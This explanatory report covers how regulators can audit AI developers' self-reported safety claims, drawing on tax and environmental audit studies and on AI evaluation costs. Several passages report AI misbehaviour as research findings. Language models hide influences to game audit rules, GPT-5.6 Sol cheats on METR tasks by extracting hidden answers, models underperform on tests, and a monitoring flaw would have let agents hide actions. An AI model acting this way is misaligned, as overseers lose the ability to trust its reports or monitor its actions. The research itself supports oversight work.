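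The language models were less strategic than this agent. When Zhang and colleagues showed them the expected reward for each possible report, they nearly always chose to hide influences under the proportional rule and to report truthfully when checks did not depend on the ratings. They adapted much less when given only a description of the audit rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they hid more influences under the proportional rule, and the increase was clearest in the two strongest models.

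A company is more likely than these models to work out what an audit rule rewards, since it can pay lawyers and consultants to help. It also has more to gain from hiding the truth, because a developer in the running example saves 20 on safeguards, while the models could avoid only a small loss from noisy measurements. The experiments therefore give regulators a reason to think about which reports they check, but don't show how many checks would keep a company honest.

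### Admissions and reassurances

Audit rules that depend on the developer's report work when they concentrate on *reassurances*, which are statements that reduce the developer's burden, and backfire when they concentrate on *admissions*, which add to it. This explains the apparent conflict between these results and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, whose best rules also depend on the report. Those rules target claims that bring a benefit, while in the experiments with language models, a high rating brings only a greater chance of being checked.

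The mixed rule includes an *audit floor*, a minimum chance of audit that applies whatever the developer reports. With k audits to divide among m claims, and a share α of them reserved for the floor, the rule is

chance of an audit = α × k/m + (1 − α) × k × s,

where s is the claim's share of the priority that the regulator assigns. Zhang and colleagues based s on the ratings, but a regulator can base it on anything.

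Suppose ten developers each make one claim, two of them have high-risk models, and the regulator can carry out two audits. A 10% floor gives every claim a 2% chance of an audit. What happens if one of the two high-risk developers considers lying depends on where the other 1.8 audits go:

| Priority | Chance of auditing an admission | Chance of auditing the lie | Average cost of lying (honesty costs 20) |
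|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 92% | 2% | 2 |
| All claims equally | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| Reassurances | 2% | 22% | 22 |

The 10% floor that fixed the proportional rule for language models would fail here if the regulator gave priority to admissions, because it would have to outweigh the $20 million cost of safeguards. For language models, it only had to outweigh measurement noise.

Even for language models, a 10% floor isn't always enough. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a developer does better by telling the truth than by hiding everything if α times the average squared influence exceeds (1 − α) times the average noise, where α is the floor's share of the checks. More influential inputs count for more in the noise average. If two of five inputs each change the answer half the time and the rest never do, the floor has to take more than 45% of the checks when each check has three trials.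 With 30 trials per check, audits are more accurate and about 8% is enough. The formula compares honesty only with hiding everything, and Zhang and colleagues relied on simulations to rule out partial lies.

A regulator that already concentrates on reassurances can also set a floor, or minimum audit rate, for other claims in case it has misjudged which claims benefit which developers. A developer might falsely declare high risk to collect a subsidy for safeguards, or admit to a minor fault to distract from a serious one. A 5% floor on the 30 high-risk declarations would add 1.5 audits per 100 developers and cost 3 million dollars. With a penalty of 80, it would deter any false declaration worth up to 4.2 to its developer.

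A regulator still has to respond to some admissions, such as a report that a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers. If a developer loses 5 from being investigated, it loses 25 by being honest and 105 by being caught lying, since it is investigated either way. The regulator then has to audit 24% of reassurances instead of 20%. It can limit the extra burden by not punishing a developer whose honest figures differ from the auditor's by no more than the margin of error.

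### Misreporting between audits

Developers that report repeatedly can also choose when to misreport and how much evidence to provide. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* simulates a firm that reports one figure, on a scale from 0 to 1, twice a year for six years. The firm overstates the figure by 0.05. An auditor who checks a report flags it if the gap from the truth is larger than sampling error could explain. The table gives the average number of rounds that passed before the auditor caught the firm:

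| Audit design | Firm always overstates | Firm is honest when it expects an audit | Firm overstates using a small sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit on a known date | 5.0 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Four random rounds, dates disclosed | 1.3 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Four random rounds, dates private | 1.3 | 2.1 | Not tested |
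| Every third round, with a minimum sample | 2.0 | Never caught | 2.0 |
| Escalation after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never caught | Never caught |

A firm that knew the audit dates could defeat every design by telling the truth on those dates. Random dates helped only when the auditor kept them private. The firm then had to guess, and the auditor caught it in all 30 simulated runs.

Keeping audit dates secret doesn't help when a report covers too few cases for an audit to detect an overstatement. A report based on 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about 0.03, so an auditor can detect an overstatement of 0.05. With 100 cases the margin is about 0.10, and the same overstatement goes undetected even if the auditor checks every round. In the simulation, requiring at least 500 cases exposed the firm at the first audit. For an AI safety test, a regulator could require a minimum number of attempts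 to break a safeguard. It would have to make exceptions for developers that honestly have few cases, because the simulated rule flags them too.

Under the escalation rule, the auditor checked two fixed rounds and, once it saw a suspicious gap, every later round. The rule was slow to catch constant overstatement, but it left half as much overstatement in unaudited rounds as checking every third round did. When the firm used a small sample, the gap triggered more audits, but none could establish a violation because the gap stayed within the margin of error. When the firm was honest on the audit dates it knew about, the auditor saw no gap and never added audits.

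More audits also produce more false alarms. About 5% of the audits of an honest firm flagged it by chance. A stricter threshold kept the chance of any false alarm over the whole period to at most 6.5%, but it slowed detection. With checks every third round, detecting a misreport that varied from round to round took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7. The simulation includes no costs or penalties, so it can't show whether a real firm would choose to behave this way.

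*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), a field study of attempts to stop illegal sales of hake, found that fish vendors adapted to inspections. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when inspections were both frequent and predictable as under any other arrangement. With each visit on a regular schedule, they learned more about when the next would come. They also froze fish more often to get around the rules, and in markets with predictable visits the rate rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second. AI developers could learn in the same way if a regulator visited the same few companies on a regular schedule.

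### Effort moves to where the auditor looks

A developer can also respond by changing its model. It may work hardest on the dangers that auditors examine and neglect the rest, even if everything it reports is true. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model this for audits that must protect the privacy of the people whose records the auditor uses. Under *differential privacy*, the auditor adds random noise to each statistic so that nobody can tell whether the data include a particular person. The auditor may release only a fixed amount of information in total, so measuring one harm more precisely means measuring another less precisely. It also has limited capacity to follow up on what it finds.

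The developer in the model sees how the auditor divides its precision and follow-up. It then minimizes the sum of the harm the audit exposes and its own spending on prevention, and ignores harm the audit doesn't detect. In one example there are three kinds of harm, each with a starting level of 1, and the first matters three times as much to society as either of the others. If the auditor treats all three equally, the developer reduces each to 0.84. If the auditor puts most of its attention on the first, the developer reduces that one to 0.69 but leaves the others at 0.95. This shift in attention raises total harm from 2.51 to 2.59 but lowers harm weighted by importance from 4.19 to 3.97.

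Shifting effort can therefore help or hurt. Burnat and Davidson prove that it hurts in a simple case with two equal harms and a developer that spends its whole prevention budget. If the audit measures one harm less precisely, and the part it misses there matters at least as much, the result is worse than if the developer had divided its effort equally. Auditing each harm in proportion to its size isn't always best either. In another example with two equal harms, one is easier to measure, and the regulator does better by auditing the harder one more precisely and the easier one less so.

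In simulations, Burnat and Davidson tested a method that predicts the developer's response before dividing the auditor's attention. They scored each policy by the harm that remained, giving more weight to harms the auditor saw less clearly. Except under the tightest privacy limits, their method scored 5–14% better than dividing attention equally when all harms mattered equally, and 20–44% better when some mattered more than others. In the second case, it also scored 13–20% better than dividing attention by importance alone. The simulated developer responded perfectly to an announced policy, and nobody has tested whether real developers do.

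Paperwork can also draw effort away from safety. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor whose customers require a minimum of documentation. The vendor provides exactly that minimum, because anything more costs money and makes its failures easier to prove. How much it spends on safety depends on the chance that someone will find evidence of harm. In their illustrative example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37% when customers find it very hard to switch vendors and so have little reason to monitor the vendor, and to 27% when switching is easier. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero, but Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit done for show would add little.

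### Should the regulator publish its rule?

Keeping audit dates secret helped in the simulation and might have helped with the fish vendors, but keeping priorities secret can waste a small budget. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, considers a tax authority with few auditors. If it audits at random, taxpayers may cheat on everything, so it can do better by announcing which items it will certainly check, since taxpayers will probably be honest about those.

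Suppose an AI regulator can audit 10 of every 100 developers, and 30 of the 100 are high-risk. If it spreads its audits evenly, each developer faces a 10% chance of an audit, which is too low to deter lying, so all 30 high-risk developers claim to be low-risk and 27 escape. The regulator could instead announce that it will audit only the 50 developers whose models used the most computing power, 15 of which are high-risk. Even if all 50 claimed to be low-risk, it could audit 20% of them, which is enough to keep those 15 honest. The 15 high-risk developers outside the group would still lie and escape. If the regulator kept its choice of group secret, every developer would again put its chance of an audit at 10%, and all 30 would lie.

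With 20 audits, the regulator could deter everyone by spreading them evenly, and announcing which group it will audit would only exempt the rest. If the safeguards needed for an honest claim cost 5 instead of 20, a 6% chance of an audit would be enough, so even 10 audits could deter everyone. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006, published version) likewise finds that incentives need to be concentrated on those for whom the desired action is costly.

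Announcing the same audit targets every year leaves the same developers unwatched. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout et al., 2010) shows that police who want to minimize crime may do best with temporary crackdowns, announced in advance, on randomly chosen targets. A regulator could randomly choose a new group of developers each year and tell them before they file. But a developer outside the group might hurry to file its riskiest claims before the next draw, so the law would have to fix the filing dates.

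Keeping the audit rate itself secret works only if developers overestimate it. If the true rate is 10% but half the high-risk developers believe it is above 20%, that half will be honest. If the true rate is 20% but half believe it is lower, that half will lie even though the regulator is auditing enough. Developers would also correct their guesses over time. Eeckhout et al. note that an older explanation of crackdowns depends on offenders systematically misjudging their chances of detection. This is even less plausible for a few large companies that face audits every year.

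A regulator with enough auditors can therefore publish its audit rates while hiding its targets, but it should hide the dates too. Publishing rates is safer than publishing a cut-off, because developers who know the cut-off know exactly what to report to escape an audit, as small businesses in Italy did when their thresholds were disclosed. If the regulator knows that one danger is much worse than the others, announcing that it will look there first draws developers' effort to the right place. If it doesn't know this, developers also learn from the announcement which dangers they can neglect.

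## What happened when tax and environmental regulators audited from self-reports?

Tax agencies and environmental regulators have used self-reports to decide whom to audit for decades, and some have let economists run experiments on real filers. The results test two assumptions behind the audit rules described so far: that people misreport when they expect to get away with it, and that an auditor who finds a false report will say so.

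### When someone else reports the same fact

In 2007 the Danish tax agency took a sample of about 42,800 taxpayers and split it at random. It examined every line of the returns from one half, without warning, and left the other half alone even where a return would normally have triggered an audit. These audits used up 21% of the agency's auditing resources that year. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, compared the inspectors' findings with what employers, banks and other third parties had already told the agency. The table gives the share of each kind of income that taxpayers under-reported:

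| Income | Also reported by a third party | Reported only by the taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 0.3% | 37% |
| Positive income, before losses and deductions | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Self-employment income | 0.9% | 11.6% |

The 37% figure probably overstates evasion. It is a share of self-reported net income, which is small because gains and deductions nearly cancel out, so even modest evasion is a large percentage of it. The 15.8% figure is a better guide to how much income people left out. But all these figures omit any evasion the inspectors missed.

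Self-employed people hid 11.6% of the income that only they reported, but less than 1% of the income that their clients also reported. This suggests that opportunity, rather than character, explains the difference. Third-party reporting wasn't randomly assigned, so Kleven and colleagues are careful about calling it the cause, but they think it implausible that so strong a link is not at least partly causal. Purely self-reported income made up only 5% of all income but accounted for 87% of the evasion that the inspectors detected.

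A tax agency's computers can compare every return with the employer's figures at almost no cost, so a wage earner who leaves out a salary will almost certainly get caught, even if the agency does few audits. An AI regulator could check a few of the facts that developers report in a similar way. A cloud company could report how much computing power a developer bought, and a testing firm could report which tests it ran and when. But there is no equivalent of an employer's record to show whether an unreleased model can help someone make a weapon. If the Danish pattern holds, developers will be accurate about computing power and test dates once others report them too, and the regulator should save its audits for claims about capabilities.

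The Danish agency also tested the effect of threatening audits. In 2008 it sent letters telling a third of the employees in the sample that it would certainly audit their next return, and another third that it would audit half of their group. The rest got no letter. The letters raised the share of people who corrected the net income on their pre-filled return from 13.4% to 15.0%, and nearly all the extra corrections increased the tax due. The threat of a certain audit had about twice the effect of the 50% threat.

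That is a small response to such high audit rates. Most employees had little unreported income to correct, and those with more could hope an audit would miss it, because inspectors have little hard evidence about self-reported income.

### Random audits first, risk scores second

Norway's tax agency used random audits to learn whom to audit later. In 2013 it identified about 310,000 taxpayers who had claimed large deductions that no third party had reported, and it checked a random 15,000 of them by mail. About 20% had claimed something they weren't entitled to. The agency used these results and about 50 facts about each person, including past returns, to build a machine-learning model that scores every taxpayer's risk from 0 to 1. For the 2014 tax year it audited all 6,500 people who scored above a threshold.

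Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019) studied both rounds in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*. In the random round, the agency corrected about 5% of the returns with scores below 0.25 and more than 40% of those with scores above 0.75. The model therefore seems to predict corrections well, but it was trained on these same audits.

The audits also changed later returns. Over the next four years, people in the random round claimed 6,707 kroner less in deductions than similar people outside it, more than the audits' average correction. The reduction was close to 18,000 kroner among people with the highest scores and close to zero among those with the lowest. Most of the lowest scorers never knew they had been audited, because the agency contacted people only if it found something wrong, and this partly explains why their claims barely changed.

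For the risk-scored round, Løyland and colleagues compared people just above the threshold with otherwise similar people just below it. Those above it claimed about 21,000 kroner less over three years. A risk-scored audit therefore reduced later claims about three times as much as a random one, mainly because it reached people with more to correct. The two rounds covered different years, so the comparison is indirect, but random audits also reduced high scorers' claims by close to 21,000 kroner.

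The agency could also have audited many more people. Its threshold was a score above 0.75, but Løyland and colleagues calculate that a mail audit, which cost about 1,330 kroner, would have paid for itself for anyone with a score above 0.2. They counted only public revenue, not the burden on taxpayers.

A regulator that judges its audits by comparing reports before and after can overstate their effect. In the study, people outside the random round claimed an average of 49,091 kroner in 2013 and 36,267 a year later, though these audits had not influenced them. The agency had picked everyone in a year when their claims were unusually high, and the claims then fell back on their own. Anyone comparing only before and after would have credited the audits with a first-year fall of about 15,000 kroner, when they caused only about 2,000 of it. An AI regulator that audits developers after alarming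 reports, and then receives less alarming ones, could make the same mistake.

### Telling firms how to avoid an audit

Norwegian taxpayers could not work out their own risk scores or the threshold, whereas Italy told small businesses exactly how much revenue to report. Each year, a firm entered details such as its costs, staff and premises into the tax agency's free software, which calculated how much revenue such a firm should have. A firm that declared at least this amount was exempt from audits under the scheme, though the agency could still audit it for other reasons.

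*Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) analysed more than 26 million of these filings from 2007 to 2016. Reports just above the threshold were roughly ten times as common as a smooth distribution would predict. Firms were probably adjusting their reports rather than their sales, since the software came out months after the business year ended. The clustering was also stronger in places with more tax evasion and in trades that sell to the public, where there is less third-party reporting.

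From 2011, a reform widened the gap in audit risk. Firms at or above the threshold gained more protection if they also passed some accounting tests, and the law encouraged the agency to look harder at the rest. Trades joined in different years, so Di Gregorio and colleagues could compare those that had joined with those still waiting. Firms moved towards the threshold from both sides, which means that some of those above it began to declare less, perhaps dishonestly. Even so, reported profits were on average 16.2% higher over the six years after a trade joined. Reported costs also rose, by about 21% in the sixth year, which offset part of the extra revenue that firms declared.

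Di Gregorio and colleagues conclude that even the original thresholds did better than a secret rule that audited everyone at the same rate would have. Italy never tried the secret rule, so this conclusion rests on their model. In the model, a small gap in audit risk is enough to draw many firms up to the threshold, and each further widening adds less than the one before. If the reform still raised declared income by widening an existing gap, then creating the gap must have raised it too. The argument requires that audits are rare and that firms above the threshold gain enough protection relative to the extra scrutiny of firms below it. It also leaves out the money that the audits themselves raised, for which there were no results.

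An AI regulator could copy the idea by predicting a model's danger from its computing power and auditing developers that report less danger than predicted. Developers would then report exactly the predicted level, as the Italian firms did. That can work well for a tax agency, because an extra 10,000 euros from one firm makes up for 10,000 missing from another. But if the developer of an unusually dangerous model reports the predicted level and escapes an audit, more candour from other developers doesn't make up for the missed danger.

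### What people learn from an audit

In Denmark, the 2007 audits raised the income that people reported the following year by 2,554 kroner on average, about 45% of what the inspectors had found. Almost all of the rise was in self-reported income. Kleven and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in beliefs. Danish inspectors contact people only when they see something to question, so the people they contact learn that the agency is good at finding errors.

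Recent American evidence is less reassuring. The US tax agency carried out more than 80% of its audits of individuals in person in the 1990s, but by 2023 it conducted about 85% by mail. An audit by mail costs about $564, compared with $6,418 in person. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, examined about 380,000 self-employed people, of whom more than 3,000 had an audit in person for the 2014 tax year and almost 14,000 had one by mail. They matched these people with similar taxpayers who had no audit, using more than 200 variables that included the agency's own risk scores, and followed what both groups reported afterwards. An early audit is one that began before the person filed the next year's return:

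| Audit | Change in tax reported afterwards |
|---|---|
| In person, early | +42% |
| In person, late | +21% |
| By mail, early | −3% in the first year, −6% in the second |
| By mail, late | +26% |

Beer and colleagues found the same pattern for audits of returns from 2010 to 2013, but they can't explain why early mail audits backfire. The impersonal format can't be the whole reason, because late mail audits improve later reporting, and so did Norway's. Two clues are that most people audited by mail said in a survey that they had never been audited, and that 40% of recipients don't answer the letters. The agency didn't choose whom to audit at random, so some hidden difference between the groups could also contribute.

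A shallow audit may show an AI developer how little the regulator can find. A questionnaire might cost a tenth as much as a team of testers, but if the developer concludes that it can get away with its next false claim, the regulator has spent money on an audit that weakens deterrence.

### Auditing whoever reports least

Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, show that the effect of an audit also depends on why the person was chosen. They had 273 people play a tax game in a Vienna laboratory. In each round, every participant in a session received the same income, decided how much of it to declare, and paid a fine if an audit exposed a false report. One group faced a 10% chance of a random audit. A second group also faced random audits but knew only that the chance was between 5% and 15%. In the third group, the experimenters audited the 10% of participants who had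 declared the least.

| Audit rule | Change in share of income declared after an audit |
|---|---|
| Random, known chance | −13.2 points |
| Random, uncertain chance | −2.8 points |
| Lowest 10% of reports | +19.2 points |

The middle figure is too small to distinguish from zero. People in the first group rated their chance of an audit 4.3 points lower just after being audited, even though the experimenters reminded them in every round that it was always 10%. Part of the measured fall in honesty also arose because people who already declared everything could only declare less. When Kasper and Rablen excluded cases where people could not move in the expected direction, the −13.2 became +7.3. The third group's result didn't need this correction. Those participants learned from an audit that most others were declaring more than they were, and they could avoid the next one by declaring more themselves.

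Kasper and Rablen measured how people changed after an audit. Earlier laboratory work on report-dependent rules, including a 1993 experiment by Alm, Cronshaw and McKee, focused on which rule produced the most honesty overall, but Kasper and Rablen see signs of similar learning in it.

Under the third rule, participants can avoid an audit without being honest, as long as their reports aren't in the lowest tenth. But reports rise because everyone tries to stay out of that tenth. This works in the laboratory because everyone has the same income, so the lowest report is also the least honest. AI models differ in how dangerous they are, so the lowest report may be an honest one. Suppose three models have true danger scores of 20, 50 and 80, and the regulator audits whichever developer reports the lowest score. The first developer honestly reports 20 and is audited every year, while the third can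 report 30 and never be audited.

A regulator could reduce this problem by comparing each report with a prediction for that model, as Italy did for firms. It could also restrict the contest to models trained with similar amounts of computing power, but each group might then contain only two or three models. Developers in such a small group could agree to under-report together, though the regulator would still audit one of them, and the others would need a way to compensate it.

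### Companies that turn themselves in

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that discover their own violations, promptly disclose them, correct them and take steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003.

Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, examined what happened to facilities covered by the Clean Air Act after they disclosed violations. Regulators scrutinized them less, especially those with good records, although the EPA had never promised this. The facilities also improved their compliance. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found better environmental performance as well, and took this as a sign that the lighter enforcement was justified.

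Facilities chose whether to disclose, so those that did may have had managers who were already planning to improve. A facility's record can also look cleaner because inspectors visit less often. In a working-paper version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short also found a decline in abnormal events that released toxic pollution, a measure that probably depends less on inspections. But they found strong evidence of this decline only among facilities with clean past records, and none among those with a history of problems, so an admission seems to be a good sign when it comes from a company that was already behaving well.

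Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more of them concerned reporting than emissions. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reached a similar conclusion by comparing 551 companies that disclosed a violation between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught. This fits the earlier worry that a company might admit something small to hide something worse, but doesn't prove it, because the EPA's offer excludes the most harmful violations. The disclosures would therefore look minor even if every company were candid.

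Companies may also disclose because they expect an inspection. Toffel and Short had earlier found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections encourage disclosure, but its comparison group was companies that regulators had already caught. Many of those companies had presumably been inspected, which makes any effect of inspections hard to detect.

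For an AI regulator, auditing developers less after they confess is more dangerous than reducing the penalty for what they confess. Suppose a developer admits to a late safety report, and the regulator rewards it by cutting the audit rate on its low-risk claims from 20% to 10%. The expected penalty for a false low-risk claim is now 10, while the claim still saves the developer 20. A developer with a high-risk model could therefore confess to something trivial and then profit from claiming that its model is low-risk. The regulator can avoid this by forgiving the late report without changing the audit rate for other claims.

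### Auditors paid by the firms they check

The inspectors in these tax studies worked for the government, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, a court order has required the more polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors measure a factory's pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors must renew their certification every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years running, and can lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid them about 24,000 rupees a year on average, less than all the required measurements would have cost at most plants, so some auditors were probably making up numbers.

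*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants, chosen at random, could no longer pick their own auditors. Instead, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated some of each auditor's readings without warning, and the auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

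Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, presumably because much lower ones would have attracted attention. The new system made these false reports 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

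About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most. They had the most to fear from accurate readings, because in practice the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The auditors' more honest reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

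Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. They have some evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped by itself, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

Suppose developers in the running example hire their own auditors, who miss four out of five false low-risk claims. Even if the regulator required an audit of every claim, a liar would face only a 20% chance of exposure, which is barely enough to deter it. If the auditors were honest, the regulator could deter lying just as well by auditing one claim in five. Such a large effect makes Gujarat's methods worth trying on the companies that test AI models.

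These measures would need some adapting for AI. When an independent agency repeats a pollution reading and gets a very different number, somebody has probably made a mistake or cheated. But two competent teams testing an AI model might honestly disagree about what it can do. The regulator could instead give auditors a model with a planted fault and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea in theoretical work by Rahman (2012), where an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether its agent reports the change. Random assignment is also weaker in a small industry, because an auditor assigned to a developer this year may hope to win consulting work from it next year.

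### A few dissimilar developers

The Danish agency could estimate how common evasion was because it audited about 20,000 similar people. An AI regulator can't get a comparable estimate from 14 audits. If five of the 70 low-risk claims in the running example were false, 14 random audits would miss all five about a third of the time, even if each audit were perfect. Finding no false claims in a year of audits is therefore weak evidence that developers are honest.

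Even audits of large random samples can miss much of the evasion. The US tax agency audited a random sample of households about every three years from 1963 to 1988. To account for what its inspectors had missed, it multiplied the evasion they found by 3.28, a factor from a 1976 survey of taxpayers. Kleven and colleagues consider this factor so imprecise that they report only the evasion inspectors detected. An AI regulator doesn't have even a rough multiplier. Its testers may fail to elicit a model's most important capabilities, and developers can hardly supply the multiplier in a survey if they don't know it either.

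Risk scores are limited by the same shortage of data. Norway's model could learn from about 3,000 people who had claimed too much. A regulator that catches one or two false claims a year would have to base its risk scores on expert judgement, and it would have few results to check that judgement against. It would do better to use the scores to set priorities than to treat them as probabilities, and to keep some audits for developers that the experts consider safe.

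Having few developers does let inspectors get to know each company, and tax evidence suggests that this matters. Kasper and Rablen describe a British study in which Advani, Elming and Shaw attributed the rise in reported income after an audit partly to what the tax authority learns. Once inspectors know what someone earned, that person can't easily report much less the following year. An AI regulator's knowledge would stay useful longest for things that change slowly, such as how a company runs and records its tests. It would be less useful for capabilities, because a developer's next model may do things that the last one couldn't, whereas most taxpayers earn about the same from one year to the next.

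## What does checking an AI claim cost, and how much can it establish?

In the running example so far, an audit costs 2 million dollars and always uncovers the truth. In practice, an auditor can check some AI claims for a few thousand dollars, while checking others takes a team several months and still leaves the answer in doubt. The difference depends mainly on what the developer claimed.

### Four kinds of check

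| Claim | Access the auditor needs | Who can do it | Published cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model achieved a certain benchmark score | Ordinary paid use of the model | Anyone who can pay for the runs | About $14,000 per model on one hard benchmark |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | A version with its safeguards off, its written reasoning, and weeks of testing | Specialist evaluators and government laboratories | $300,000–600,000 |
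| A safeguard works | The safeguard as deployed, with the power to switch parts of it off | Experts in attacking models and software | Three weeks' work by one person in a pilot |
| Staff followed a procedure | Logs, decision records and interviews | Auditors with some technical help | $1 million or more, over several months |

The two largest figures come from *Frontier AI Auditing*, where Brundage and colleagues call them loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Each figure covers a whole audit. If a $1 million audit settled ten claims about one company, each check would cost $100,000 instead of the $2 million used in the example.

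Benchmark scores are cheap to check because the auditor only has to use the model as a customer would. In *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in a form a computer can verify, researchers ran nine models on 341 tasks for $125,606, or about $14,000 per model. At that price, a regulator could rerun one score for each of the 70 low-risk models in the example for about $1 million. More than half of the money went on tasks that at most one of the nine models could solve, so testing costs most at the limit of what models can do. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs thousands of dollars for some models, and warns that such prices shut out academic groups. A regulator can afford these tests, but they establish only how the model did on those tasks.

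To check that a dangerous capability is absent, an auditor has to test the model with its safeguards off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. The auditor also needs time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that longer access lets evaluators build tests for the particular model and repeat them often enough to rule out luck. Longer access also means more supervision by the company and perhaps a later release. Even then, models can underperform on tests, so a low score doesn't prove that the capability is absent.

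An auditor can refute a claim about a safeguard in a few weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says that it has fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this, so the audit doesn't establish that the fixes work.

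How much a check can establish about a procedural claim depends largely on who could have changed the records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a low grade to logs that the developer controls and a higher one to logs whose digital fingerprint an outsider recorded at the time, because the fingerprint would reveal any later edit. It would not reveal that a log was false from the start.

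### A test with three answers

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model should complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
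|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a developer had claimed that the horizon was no more than 40 hours. The first method supports the claim, the third contradicts it, and the second is inconclusive. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the first and third methods define success differently. A regulator that uses such a test as a legal threshold therefore has to say in advance how it will score cheating. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. According to the same page, one measurement takes about 1,000 runs, several people to review suspicious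 ones, and at least one to two weeks.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside check relied on some of the developer's own numbers. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

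### Audits that miss lies

Let d be the detection probability of an audit. A liar now gets caught only if the regulator audits the claim and the audit succeeds, so the deterrence condition becomes

p × d ≥ G / (G + F).

In the running example the right-hand side is 20%. If d is 0.5, the regulator has to audit 40% of low-risk claims, or 28 audits per 100 developers, which costs 56 million dollars instead of 28 million. If d is 0.2, it has to audit every low-risk claim. Below 0.2, no audit rate deters lying, so the regulator needs better audits, a higher penalty or a smaller gain from lying. With d at 0.1, the penalty would have to rise from 80 to 180 even if the regulator audited everyone.

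The condition also shows how to choose between shallow and deep audits. Deterring lies costs 14 × c / d per 100 developers, where c is the price of an audit and d is the share of lies it catches, so the regulator should look for the lowest c / d. An audit that costs 0.45 million dollars and catches a quarter of lies would need an 80% audit rate, for a total of 25 million dollars. One that costs 2 million and catches 80% would need a 25% rate, for a total of 35 million. The shallow audit costs less overall, but if it caught only 19% of lies, it would deter nobody even if every claim were audited. A regulator that is unsure how many lies its audits catch therefore has a reason to pay for the deeper one.

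Nobody knows d for real claims by AI developers, because nobody knows how many false claims auditors have missed. The closest evidence comes from flaws that researchers planted. Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment* reported in July 2025 that three of four human teams had found a hidden objective that Anthropic had trained into a model. Teams of AI agents found up to 42% of planted behaviours. A detection probability of 0.42 would require an audit rate of 48%. Auditors' tools have changed a good deal since then, but so have the models. A developer with something to hide would also cooperate less than Anthropic did in its own experiment.

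Using more AI auditors helps less than one might expect if they are built on the same model as the system they are checking. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula, the chance that k such auditors all miss a fault is

γ + (1 − γ) × q^k,

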